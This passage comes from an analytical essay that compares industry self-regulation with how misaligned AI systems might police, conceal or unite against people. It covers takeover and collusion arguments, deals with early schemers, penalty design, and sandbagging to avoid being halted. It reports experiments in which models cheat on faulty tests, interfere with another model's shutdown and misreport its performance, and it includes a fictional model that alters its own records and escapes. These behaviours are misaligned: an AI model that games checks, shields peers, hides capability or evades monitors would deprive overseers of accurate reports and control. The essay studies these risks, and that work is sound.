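The theory may not describe this industry's main problem, though. Activists who object to chlorine itself would still object if every plant were as safe as the best one, because that plant also makes chlorine. The worst performers matter more for accidents, or for old technology that some producers have given up and others haven't. For example, many European plants used mercury to make chlorine, and the industry had promised to phase this out by 2020. European rules then moved the deadline up to the end of 2017,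 so the slowest companies had to act whatever their competitors did.

Euro Chlor, a trade association, credits its earlier leaders with helping to restore chlorine's good name. It is judging its own work, and it doesn't separate the effect of better plants from that of better publicity.

### Whether offshore drillers copied the nuclear model

The BP spill of 2010 is a rough test of whether an industry will adopt strong self-policing when it has a working model to copy. In January 2011 the presidential commission that investigated the spill recommended that oil companies create a safety institute like the nuclear industry's. It wanted the new body to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, which also lobbied against regulation.

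The companies followed part of the advice. They founded the Center for Offshore Safety the same year, but as part of the American Petroleum Institute. It promotes good practice and publishes pooled safety figures, and outside auditors check members' safety management systems. It doesn't grade companies and share the grades with their rivals' chief executives. The government later required offshore operators to have accredited outsiders audit their systems, so the audits now have some legal force.

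This looks more like Responsible Care after 2005 than like the nuclear institute. Oil companies had some reason to hold back. They compete over drilling technology and don't want rivals examining it. Most utilities in the 1980s sold electricity in separate territories, so they had few secrets to protect from one another. A single blowout is also less likely to end all offshore drilling than a meltdown is to end nuclear power. Most oil shares reacted little to the BP spill, which suggests as much.

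### The cases compared

| Industry | Members | How well they can observe each other | Power to punish | Outside enforcer | Ease of exit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chemicals | About 180 companies in 1988 | Poor at first; mostly self-reports until audits became compulsory | Embarrassment; expulsion that it hardly used | None for the codes | Easy; a company can leave and go on making chemicals | Calmer investors; no good evidence of less pollution; uncertain effect on accidents |
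| US nuclear power | All operators, several dozen | Good; expert teams and shared grades | Shame before peers, letters to directors, pressure through the insurer | Strong; the regulator can close a plant | Very hard | Probably safer plants, but some serious problems missed |
| New York banks, 1853–1913 | 50 to 60 | Very good; weekly reports and audits on demand | Loss of emergency loans, removal of managers, expulsion | Weak | Possible, but dangerous in a panic | Fewer failures among members; could not contain the 1907 panic |
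| European chlorine | About 40 producers | Partial; common goals and reporting | Weak | European law, which eventually overtook a voluntary deadline | Easy to leave the association, hard to escape the label "chlorine" | Some progress, slowing by 2010 |
| US offshore drilling | Part of the industry | Limited; audits and pooled figures | Weak | Moderate; the government requires audits | Easy to leave the center, but not the legal duties | Nuclear model only partly copied |

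The clearing house and the nuclear institute have the best records. In both, experts inspected members closely, and a failing member stood to lose something it badly needed. The bankers did this with little government enforcement, so such enforcement is not always necessary. But few trade associations control anything as valuable as cash in a panic, and those that don't have to rely on an insurer or a regulator to impose a penalty. Having few members doesn't seem to be enough by itself, since there were fewer chlorine producers than banks and they had nothing comparable.

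Comparing five industries can't show which of these differences mattered most, especially since researchers didn't pick the industries at random. *Wall Street as Community of Fate*, a law article about self-regulation in finance, quotes a 1997 paper in which Gunningham and Rees name nuclear power and chemicals as the best examples of industries that believed their survival depended on self-control. Three years later, King and Lenox published their pollution results, which showed that the chemical industry was a much weaker example than its reputation suggested.

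Attempts at self-policing that fail early leave little to study. After a sweatshop was discovered in El Monte, California, in 1995, some clothing companies tried to form an alliance against sweatshops with their main competitors. Yue and Ingram report that the competitors suspected a trick to gain an advantage over them, and the alliance never formed.

Other industry groups form and then split. Winn, MacDonald and Zietsma (2008), in *Managing Industry Reputation*, studied forestry and salmon farming in British Columbia over two decades, using 86 interviews and about 6,000 newspaper articles. Environmentalists and indigenous groups were attacking both industries. The forest companies at first ignored their critics and had protesters arrested, then paid for a $1 million advertising campaign and founded a second association to argue their case. The forest companies stopped presenting a common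 front in 1998, and the salmon farmers did the same in 2003.

Leading firms were among those that broke away, and Winn and colleagues found that they did so partly to survive and partly to gain an edge over competitors. The forest companies' critics objected most to clear-cutting, which means felling every tree in an area, and in 1998 MacMillan Bloedel, one of the largest companies, announced that it would stop. A nuclear utility couldn't break away like this, because it couldn't give up what frightened people without closing its reactors.

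## The argument applied to separate misaligned AIs

Separate AI systems could all suffer for what one of them does, as forest companies and nuclear utilities have. Suppose several systems are *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue aims their developers and users didn't intend and would reject. If people catch one system misbehaving, they may restrict all of them. That risk might lead the other systems to hold it back to protect themselves, or to side with it against the people who could restrict them.

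### The argument in steps

1. Several AI systems are misaligned, and their aims differ from one another's as well as from people's.
2. Each can do more for its aims if people let it keep running unchanged.
3. When people catch one system misbehaving, they may shut down, retrain or restrict the others too.
4. Each system therefore loses something when another gets caught.
5. The systems can find out something about what the others do, and can influence it.
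6. So they may restrain one another.
7. Or they may unite against the people who impose the penalty.

The last two steps are rival conclusions, and the first five don't settle which is right. In step 4, a system loses only if another is caught misbehaving. It can avoid that loss by preventing the misbehaviour, hiding it, or weakening the people who would catch it.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses bargaining theory and biology to examine when people would stay better off for having AI. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying misaligned systems to reveal themselves. Neither these works nor the other writings on AI coalitions discussed below compare AI systems with chemical companies, so the comparison is an inference. The record of Responsible Care can suggest, but not confirm, how such systems might behave.

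### Matching companies to AI systems

| Chemical industry | AI systems |
|---|---|
| A company with its plants | A model with its running copies |
| An accident | Misbehaviour that people notice |
| The public, regulators, investors and insurers | Users, governments and the companies that run the models |
| Lost trust, stricter rules, lower share prices | Shutdown, retraining, restrictions or bans |
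| The trade association | No obvious counterpart |

The chemical companies in this table correspond to the AIs, not to the companies that build them. An AI company can impose the penalty itself by retraining or withdrawing its model. AI companies also share a reputation with one another, and the evidence from the chemical industry applies much more directly to that relationship than to the one among AIs. These two roles can conflict, because a company that hides its model's misbehaviour to protect its own reputation also shields the model from the penalty.

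The analogy is weakest when it compares a chemical accident to an AI's misbehavior. No chemical company wants its plant to leak, and a leak destroys its own property, so it has some reason to take care even if nobody blames it. A misaligned system may want to do something that people would punish, such as copying itself to another computer, and it would gain nothing by holding back except avoiding the punishment. Replacing a faulty valve also keeps a plant safer after the public loses interest, whereas a system that holds back out of fear may stop once the risk of punishment has passed.

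It is also fairly clear that companies want profit, but much less clear what an AI system "wants", a question Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises. Mohseni treats a system's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does, without assuming anything about its inner life. That is enough for the argument here, provided the system behaves consistently. A system whose aims change from one conversation to the next has no stable interest in its own future, let alone in how other systems behave.

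### Whether people can tell AI systems apart

The public seems to judge AI systems as a group. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, that either behaved normally or deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. They then rated how likely such assistants in general were to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7. The malicious software story raised the average rating from 2.7 to 3.9 for chatbots and from 2.7 to 3.5 for human assistants, but the difference between the two increases wasn't statistically significant.

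In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the questions were about AIs or humans in general. The misbehaving AI still lowered people's opinion of all AIs, but the misbehaving human didn't lower their opinion of humanity. Manoli and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Longoni and others, in which an AI's mistake over welfare benefits counted against other AIs more than an official's mistake counted against other officials.

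People formed these opinions after a short story, and thinking worse of AI is much less drastic than deciding to shut systems down. Ezal also had no maker to blame. With a real model, people might blame the developer instead of AI in general, much as most of the stock market loss from Bhopal fell on Union Carbide. Developers can tell systems apart much better than the public can, because they know which model was running and keep records of what it did.

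A legislature is therefore more likely than a developer to impose a collective penalty. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a fictional scenario written with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes both kinds of response. A model removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die. Its developer withdraws that model, while Congress makes all the leading AI companies submit their models for government testing. This resembles what happened after the BP spill, when the government tightened the rules for every company that drilled offshore, although the story isn't evidence.

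### Whether one system's failure says much about the others

Copies of one model run on the same *weights*, the numbers a developer sets by training the model. If one copy sabotages its work, the others would probably do the same in the same circumstances, so withdrawing every copy is more like replacing a faulty valve in every plant that has one than like punishing Dow for Union Carbide's leak. The exception is a copy that misbehaved because of something particular to its situation, such as a malicious user's instructions.

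Different models are less alike, but they aren't independent. Abram Demski points out in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) that even hundreds of leading AI companies would all train their models with similar methods and data. If those methods produce misaligned systems at one company, they may well do so at the others, so people would have good reason to check every model after one serious incident.

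The similarity between systems that justifies a common response also makes them less likely to police each other. Two systems with the same aims have little reason to compete, and one might even accept its own shutdown if that left the other free to pursue those aims. Redwood Research thinks that separately trained misaligned systems probably won't share aims if training could have produced many different ones, and suggests that developers could vary the training data to make shared aims even less likely.

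The argument therefore holds only if the systems fail in similar ways but want different things. For example, two models trained in the same way might each care about their own survival, which would give them the same fault but conflicting aims. Current models have both cooperated and fought with one another. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, while Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) reports that Anthropic agents with incompatible tasks started fighting.

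### Whether AI systems can watch and punish each other

Anyone who has a model's file can look at its weights, but nobody can simply read its intentions from them. This weakens the common idea that AI systems could trust each other because they could read each other's code. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares that idea to people coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. A system might instead run a copy of another one and see what it does in various situations. Like a nuclear inspection, this would reveal less if the copy could tell it was being tested.

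AI systems that people use to check other systems are better placed. They see the other systems' work every day, so they are more like the nuclear industry's evaluation teams than like chemical companies reading each other's annual reports. But the systems doing the checking might be misaligned too.

Mohseni models this problem. Versions of an AI spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned version leaves some of its resources to people, while a misaligned one keeps everything, so the misaligned version spreads unless punishment takes away its advantage. It spreads if

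chance of getting caught × share of resources taken away < share that aligned versions leave to people.

Suppose aligned versions leave 20% of their resources to people, while a misaligned version has an 80% chance of getting caught and losing half of its resources. The misaligned version's expected loss is 40%, twice what aligned versions give up, so misaligned versions die out. But if the inspectors come from the same population, and misaligned inspectors never catch anyone, each new misaligned version makes inspection weaker. With these numbers, misaligned versions take over once they make up more than half of the population. If the initial chance of getting caught is only 50%, they take over once they exceed 20%.

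Mohseni concludes that people should find monitors outside the population they want to monitor. But the model assumes that misaligned inspectors are useless, which contradicts the argument for self-policing. Punishments in the model fall only on the culprit, so a misaligned inspector gains nothing by reporting one. A collective penalty would hurt the inspector too, so it might intervene. But it might instead warn the culprit to be more careful, and the inspection reports would look the same in either case.

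Even a system that disapproves of another's conduct may have little power over it. It can refuse to cooperate, try persuasion or interfere with the other's work, but it can't cancel the other's insurance or withhold emergency loans. Its strongest option is to tell people, as the nuclear institute did when it sent its complaints about Peach Bottom to the regulator. But if people respond by restricting every system, the one that told them is restricted too.

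### How many systems there are and how long they last

There may be millions of running copies but only a few leading models. If the copies of each model act together, they resemble a concentrated industry, where the theory of free-riding predicts more restraint than in a crowded one. A model with a million copies would bear much of the loss if one copy's misbehaviour led to restrictions, just as a company with many plants gained more than a company with few from making each plant safe. If each copy cares only about its own task or survival, there are millions of separate parties, and almost none has a reason to police the others.

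Small groups can also conspire more easily. Being few in number helped New York's bankers inspect one another, but it would equally have helped them keep secrets.

A system's expected lifetime matters because a penalty deters it only if it expects to still be running when the penalty comes. Suppose the chance of discovery is 50% and a clean record is worth 10 in the next period. Under Tirole's condition for honesty, a system that gives the next period a weight of 0.9 stays honest unless it gains more than 4.5 by cheating. If it expects its developer to replace it soon, and the weight falls to 0.2, it will cheat for any gain above 1.

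Redwood Research thinks an early misaligned system should expect more capable models to replace it. A threat to restrict AI in general would then mostly concern its successors, and it may not care about them. The Bhopal plant was also due to close when it leaked. Some systems might have aims that outlast them, such as filling the world with some kind of object. They would care whether later systems were free to act, but only if they expected those systems to share their aims or reward them for helping.

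### Whether misaligned systems would unite

Several writers expect misaligned AIs to cooperate against people despite having different aims. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that if two AIs can achieve more by working together at people's expense, it is rational for them to do so. It adds that very capable AIs may cooperate more easily than people do, because they can communicate faster and might be able to inspect one another's workings.

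*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* illustrates the point about communication with a member of a pre-industrial tribe who tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they meet with each other far more often than with the tribe. The power he approaches considers his offer, but its rival finds out and makes a better one, so the two powers combine against the tribe. On this view, the strong can ally without any loyalty to each other, as long as they can negotiate more easily among themselves than with the weak.

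According to a critical reply to the essay, misaligned systems are rivals almost by definition. In its account, partly aligned systems would form a coalition around people's interests, as the Allies did in the Second World War, and this would drive the misaligned ones to band together against them. This is more hopeful than the colonial story, but it depends on some capable systems being at least partly aligned.

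The chemical industry offers some support for the pessimists. Companies that competed for customers still lobbied together against regulation, and in Australia they jointly resisted a disclosure rule. But they could hope only to weaken the regulator, while a group of very capable AI systems might be able to get rid of it.

In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Lukas Finnveden argues that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one to oppose them, would probably overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Tom Davidson asks why they would make deals with each other rather than with some group of people. A single faction that sided with people could report the others. People can also use courts and contracts that they mean to uphold, whereas conspirators who plan to break the law have less reason to believe each other's promises.

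Another commenter, GideonF, suggests that one system might help people defeat two others in return for 80% of all future resources, which is better than the third it would get by conspiring with the other two. Whether the offer is better depends on how much the system trusts people. If the conspiracy has a 90% chance of succeeding and giving each member its third, each can expect 30% of future resources on average. An offer of 80% is better only if the system thinks people are more than 37.5% likely to keep their word. Thane Ruthenis replies that people couldn't enforce or check any deal with a superintelligence, which would betray them once they were no longer useful. Finnveden doubts that people would ever credibly offer so much.

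The numbers are very different for weaker systems. Redwood Research counts a misaligned system as early if it has no more than about a 1% chance of gaining substantial control of the future. A third of the spoils with a 1% chance of success is worth only 0.33% of future resources. People could beat this by offering 1%, even if the system thought they were only 50% likely to keep their promise. This assumes the system values resources in proportion to their amount. If a modest amount would satisfy it, people could win it over with an even smaller offer.

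So step 7 becomes more plausible as systems grow stronger. Mohseni gives another reason, arguing that people have leverage over an AI only while it depends on what they supply, or while they can impose losses that are large compared with what it can produce. He explicitly assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable. If he is right, a collective penalty works best on the least dangerous systems.

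### Rewarding a system that reports misalignment

Redwood Research's proposal relies on early AI systems being in a weak position. Such a system can side with people, who already exist and can negotiate with it, or with later AIs, which may not share its aims and can't yet promise it anything. In exchange for payment, it might show how it deceives its developers, stop sabotaging their research, or give honest advice on making the next model safe. The money would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests, but most of it would be unavailable until people could judge whether the system had kept the agreement.

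People might have to pay only one or a few systems. Redwood Research compares this with a siege in which many inhabitants could open the gates and the defenders can't afford to pay them all. People are in the attackers' position here, because they need only a few of the systems to change sides. This is an advantage over ordinary self-policing, where everyone waits for somebody else to pay for it.

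The biggest obstacle is that the system may not believe the offer. People write its training data, choose what it reads and can erase its memory of the negotiation, so a false promise might look exactly like a real one. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* calls the system's position very vulnerable for this reason. A record of kept promises would help, and so would small deals in which people fulfill their side immediately.

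*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is more optimistic about people's credibility but adds other difficulties. An AI company can't promise a share of the distant future on humanity's behalf, and a safety organisation can't promise anything that requires the company's consent. The period in which deals are useful may also be short if AI improves quickly, because systems might go in a single step from being so weak that no deal is needed to being so strong that they wouldn't accept one. The value of a deal is roughly the product of what each side gains and how far each can trust the other, so mistrust can make even a very good bargain worthless.

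People can often check evidence of misalignment at once, unlike a promise never to attempt a takeover. The taxonomy gives the example of a retired system that reviews its own records and points out where its copies secretly sabotaged safety research. People could then look at the records themselves.

A reward could also attract false reports. Redwood Research expects that some systems would offer to confess when they had never schemed, and suggests rewarding only those that turn out to have been scheming and able to help. Reports about other systems are harder to judge. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* describes a scenario in which the government orders two rival models to test each other. The aligned model becomes increasingly sure that the other is misaligned, but the misaligned model has already altered its own records and points out everything suspicious about its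 accuser. The human experts find the results ambiguous, and by the time they shut down the misaligned model, a copy has escaped.

### What each response would look like

| Response | What AI systems would do | Effect on people's safety |
|---|---|---|
| Policing | Refuse to help with a harmful act, block it or report it | Safer, unless the culprit merely waits for a better moment |
| Free-riding | Leave the watching to others and misbehave when it pays | No safer |
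| Splintering | Offer evidence of being different, such as opening their workings to inspection, or accuse the others | Safer only if a misaligned system can't fake the evidence |
| Concealment | Delete records, keep one another's secrets, behave well under observation | Less safe, because people lose the warning |
| Uniting against people | Work together to weaken those who can shut them down | Much less safe |

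Policing and concealment can produce the same public record. Suppose AI systems make 100 harmful attempts a year and people notice 30% of them, so they record 30 incidents. If the systems police each other and make only 60 attempts, the record falls to 18. It also falls to 18 if they still make 100 attempts but hide them well enough that people notice only 18%. If they make 150 attempts and people notice 10%, the record falls to 15, so the case with the most attempts looks the best.

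A fall in known incidents is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless people know what share of incidents they are missing. The chemical industry had an independent measure in the Toxics Release Inventory, although companies supplied the figures. For AI systems, people would need evidence that doesn't depend on what the systems say about themselves or on how they behave when they know someone is watching.

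Even a real fall in harmful attempts wouldn't show that systems had become less misaligned. The threat of restrictions gives a misaligned system a reason to postpone acting on its aims, but it doesn't change them, and while the system waits, its record would be as clean as an aligned system's.

### Collective or individual penalties

A made-up example shows how the choice of penalty affects a system that knows about another's plans. The system values its own continued operation at 100. The other is about to do something harmful, and people have a 30% chance of noticing. If they notice, there is a 50% chance that they impose restrictions, which cost any system they cover its entire 100. The first system can stop the other at a cost of 5. It can instead help to hide the act at a cost of 2, which reduces the chance that people notice to 10%. Or it can report the plan, in which case people are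 certain to know. These are its expected losses:

| What the system does | People restrict every system | People restrict only the culprit | People restrict every system except one that reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | **0** | 15 |
| Stops the act | **5** | 5 | 5 |
| Helps to hide it | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Reports it | 50 | **0** | **0** |

A purely collective penalty gives the system a reason to intervene, in line with the argument for self-policing. But it makes reporting by far the worst choice, and stopping the act is only slightly better than hiding it. If the loss from stopping it were 8 instead of 5, the system would hide it. Early supporters of collective liability expected group members to give up information about the culprit, but that works only once outsiders know about the offence and are already punishing everyone. Before then, informing triggers the punishment, which also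 falls on the informant.

If people restrict only the culprit, another AI that sees the act no longer has a reason to hide it or stop it. That AI is indifferent between reporting and doing nothing, so even a small reward makes reporting its best choice. This approach requires people to identify the culprit correctly, and it leaves any other system with the same fault unrestricted.

Exempting the system that reports combines the two. Competition authorities similarly offer leniency to the first cartel member that confesses. If several systems know about the plan, each also has to worry that another will report it first. If a system puts the chance of this at 40%, staying silent carries an expected loss of at least 0.40 × 50, or 20, which makes a conspiracy harder to maintain. But the reporting system may be misaligned itself, so rewarding it by leaving it in operation would be dangerous. Redwood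 Research's foundation suggests a better way to reward it, since people could compensate a system that they had shut down.

A penalty that covers everyone can also give well-behaved systems a reason to hide things. Mohseni considers a policy of halting any AI that people know to be highly capable. Under this policy, a highly capable system will pretend to be less capable, whatever its aims, if it loses less by pretending than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. If continuing is worth 100 and tests expose the pretence 70% of the time, the system will pretend as long as it loses less than 30 by doing so. Aligned and misaligned systems then behave alike, so people learn little from the tests and can't treat the pretence as a sign of misalignment. Mohseni advises against deciding whether to halt an AI based on its capability alone.

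AI systems may also doubt the threat of a collective penalty. A general shutdown would hurt people who rely on AI for their work, and a system that expects them to back down has little reason to restrain the others. A threat against one model is easier to carry out, because its users can switch to another.

Restricting many systems at once may still be justified for people's own protection. After a serious incident, people may not know which models share the fault, and a pause while they find out could be worthwhile even if it discourages future reports. They can limit the damage by restricting only systems that plausibly share the cause, such as copies of one model or models trained in the same way, and by releasing each one as it passes inspection. The prospect of release gives a system a reason to cooperate with inspectors, which it would lack if it stayed restricted whatever they found.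 Reliable inspection is difficult, however. A test of paperwork did little to separate clean chemical plants from dirty ones, and a capable AI may be better than any plant manager at passing tests.

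## Experiments with current AI models

Researchers have begun to test language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for some of the tendencies that self-policing would require. In some experiments, models play games in which each player gains by leaving the work to others. In others, a model learns that a teammate has cheated, or has to grade another model that faces shutdown if it fails. These experiments are evidence of how readily models contribute, punish, report or cover up. They are only indirect evidence of what a collective penalty would do, because no model in them loses anything when people catch another one misbehaving.

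### Contributing to a common fund and paying to punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same model play a game much like the ones Ostrom reviewed. In each of 15 rounds, every copy received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before the players shared it equally. Each copy also chose between two groups. In one, members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other after seeing what each had contributed. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took away three.

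Llama 3.3 70B nearly always joined the group that allowed punishment, and it contributed 18.7 tokens a round on average, about as many as people had in an earlier experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, a *reasoning model* (one that works through a problem step by step before it answers), contributed only 5.4, and in 69% of cases it gave five tokens or fewer. But reasoning models differed a lot. At its medium setting, o3-mini always joined the group that allowed punishment and contributed about 11 tokens. Each model played at most five games, and two played only one.

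Even the most cooperative models hardly punished anyone. People in the earlier experiment gave out 1.66 punishments for every reward, while the models ranged from none for GPT-4o to 0.88 for o3-mini at its highest setting. This matters because a group has to keep giving rewards for as long as its members behave well, whereas a credible threat of punishment takes few resources if nobody misbehaves.

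*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four companies' models with and without reasoning, using 100 trials of each game. In a one-round public-goods game, GPT-4o contributed in 96 trials and the reasoning model o1 in 20. Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100 and its reasoning version in 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed little, contributing in 99 trials without reasoning and 93 with it.

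Reasoning had a less consistent effect on punishment. In one game, a model could pay to punish a player who had mistreated somebody else. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials, and the reasoning model o1 did so in 59. But DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, punished in all 100, although it contributed in none of its 100 trials of the public-goods game. This resembles the hypocrisy that Heckathorn described, in which members make others cooperate without cooperating themselves, except that DeepSeek-R1 made the two choices in separate games.

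A model can also penalise another by cooperating with it less. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated less with partners who had a bad reputation. Their average cooperation score was 41.5 with those partners and 61.9 with partners who had a good reputation. How generously the partner actually played mattered far more than its reputation. Misaligned systems could penalise each other this way without telling people anything, but it works only against a system that needs the others' cooperation.

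### A loss that the whole group shares

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses the game that most resembles a collective penalty. Six players each start with 40 units, which they can contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends up with less than 120 units, a disaster may wipe out everything the players have left. An equal share of the target is 20 units each, and the group benefits from contributing it only if the chance of disaster is above 50%. At a 10% chance, players keep an average of 36 units each if nobody contributes, compared with 20 if everyone contributes an equal share.

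Five models played 3,950 of these games. With the standard instructions, four of the five paid about an equal share whether the chance of disaster was 10% or 90%. People playing by the same rules had reached the target in half of their games at 90% and in none at 10%. Most of the models paid even when there was no chance of disaster and paying could only lose them units. Huynh and colleagues then used more neutral wording and added that only the player's own final cash mattered. The table gives the average number of units each player paid.

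| Model | No risk, standard instructions | No risk, told to maximise own cash | 10% risk, told to maximise own cash | 90% risk, told to maximise own cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

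Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying a full share at high risk. The Claude and Gemini results aren't necessarily mistakes, because a very cautious player might sensibly pay a full share to avoid even a 10% chance of losing everything. But when the researchers asked separately which strategy earned more on average, both models mostly gave the right answer for each level of risk and still played the same way. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found similar rigidity in the older Qwen 2.5 models, whose contributions to a common fund stayed level or rose over ten rounds, while people's contributions fell.

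If this is typical, making a collective penalty harsher or more likely would do little to make such models more careful. The game also shows that restraint by most members may achieve little. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target when it played with copies of itself. When five copies of Gemini played with one copy of Qwen3-235B, which usually stopped contributing in the last round, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini players had no way to warn or punish the newcomer, so this result doesn't show whether they would have policed it.

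AI agents can sometimes manage a shared resource better by making their own rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and could vote on how to run it. When fish were plentiful, being able to vote raised the chance that all five survived by 22.5 percentage points, but it gave no such advantage when there were too few fish to keep them all alive.

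### Misaligned agents that can report one another

The best evidence on policing comes from models that researchers made misaligned on purpose. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) gave copies of Qwen3-Next-80B extra training on bad advice and insecure code, which made them misbehave in unrelated tasks too. They mixed these with equal numbers of copies trained on good advice and secure code. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and at first every report, true or false, removed the accused agent.

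In two simulations, the agents competed for customers, either with social media posts or as rival chatbots. The misaligned agents filed many false reports, and well-behaved agents disappeared almost as fast as misbehaving ones. In a third, the agents fished in the same lake, and the misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think this was strategic. A seller benefits from removing any competitor, but an agent that overfishes is a particular threat to everyone who depends on the lake.

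This gives some support to the idea that a shared loss makes misaligned systems police each other, especially since the misaligned agents broke the rules more often than the others. But the shared loss came from overfishing itself, and reporting it removed only the culprit. Under a collective penalty, the loss would come from people finding out about the violation, so an accurate report could hurt the informant as much as the offender.

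The result also depended on how the researchers produced the misalignment. When they told ordinary copies to win at all costs, those agents filed false reports in the fishery too, and removed so many other agents that the fishery collapsed within three rounds. Ye and Steinhardt got better results by having a small model check the reports and by giving less weight to agents that had filed false ones, with a penalty that grew each time they did it again. Anyone who rewarded AI systems for reporting others would probably need similar safeguards.

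### Reporting a teammate that cheats

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested seven ordinary models in 420 teams. Each team had three copies of one model and a fourth member whose messages the researchers wrote. The copies worked on programming tasks in which a faulty automatic test contradicted the instructions, so they could pass every test only by cheating. In a third of the teams, the fourth member said that it had cheated and that everyone did. In another third, it said that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why in its report. In the rest, it stayed silent.

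Claude Opus 5.5 told the user about the teammate's cheating in 93% of its final reports, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 87%. The other five models (Kimi K3, Gemini 3.6 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.7-Plus) did so in about 6% of theirs. GPT-5.6 Sol never read the teammate's message, but the figure is still under 8% when that model is excluded.

The two Claude models did not cheat in any team, while the other five cheated often or nearly always. So the models that reported misconduct were the ones that behaved well. But the argument for self-policing depends on systems that would misbehave still restraining each other. The cheating models had no particular reason to restrain their teammates, because they faced no stated penalty if a teammate was exposed. They may also have had a reason to keep quiet, since a user who learned that one agent had cheated on a faulty test might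 check whether the others had done the same.

Hardly any agents tried to correct the cheating teammate privately. Of the 420 agents in teams with such a teammate, 332 read its message, but only two replied to it directly. Both were copies of Claude Opus 5.5, and both urged the teammate to tell its user. However, the researchers had instructed the agents not to discuss their tasks with each other, so private correction broke the rules.

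Misconduct also spread between agents. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 45% of cases when the fourth member had been honest, 78% when it was silent and 98% when it admitted cheating. The effect was much smaller across all the models, because several of them either always cheated or never did. Among agents that cheated, 14% described cheating as normal after the teammate's admission, compared with 3% when the teammate was silent, and a few called it "the team norm". One system's misbehaviour may lead others to copy it before any of them tries to stop it.

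Telling the agents that a human auditor would read their team's chat had little effect on reporting. They mentioned the teammate's cheating in 31% of final reports when told about the auditor and 29% when not, a difference that could be due to chance. Being checked can also make a model more careful about appearances. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 cases of cheating on similar tasks and found that in 35% of them, the model had considered whether a reviewer would notice.

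### Shielding another model

Potter and colleagues reported in 2026 that models sometimes resist the shutdown of another model they have worked with. *Peer Preservation in LLMs: A Replication and Deep Dive* independently repeated their experiments on GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, with at least 50 runs per condition. Some models interfered with the other model's shutdown or misreported how well it had performed. They did this more when their records described a good working relationship with it.

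The direction of this effect replicated more consistently than its size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original results, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective of the other model but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less protective. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models were generally less protective.

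The replication replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation. Across four models, the person received about as much protection as the AI had. This counts against the idea that models protect other AIs out of loyalty, though a false evaluation misleads people whether it benefits a person or an AI. Claude models sometimes openly refused the task instead of giving a false evaluation, which at least let people know they objected.

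The evaluating model lost nothing if the other model failed, so it had no selfish reason to protect the other model. A collective penalty would give it one. If a model already protects its colleague without a selfish reason, the threat of shared punishment may strengthen its habit of concealment.

These experiments varied how well the two had worked together, but not whether the other was a copy, a related model or a stranger. Other work suggests this matters too. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) found that four models' cooperation in a public-goods game changed significantly depending on whether they were told they were playing with "another AI agent" or with themselves.

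Models also tend to judge their own work leniently. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions, and each tended to favour its own. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly weakened this bias. If they had been deliberately favouring copies of themselves, that information should have strengthened it, so they may just prefer answers that resemble what they would have written.

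In other cases, authorship itself seems to matter. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judge the same action more leniently when it appears to be their own, especially when it is incorrect code or a harmful action on a computer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which judges favoured models from their own family. The cause may not make much difference for policing, because a model that checks its copies will tend to excuse the faults it shares with them, even if it isn't trying to protect them.

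### Other explanations for these results

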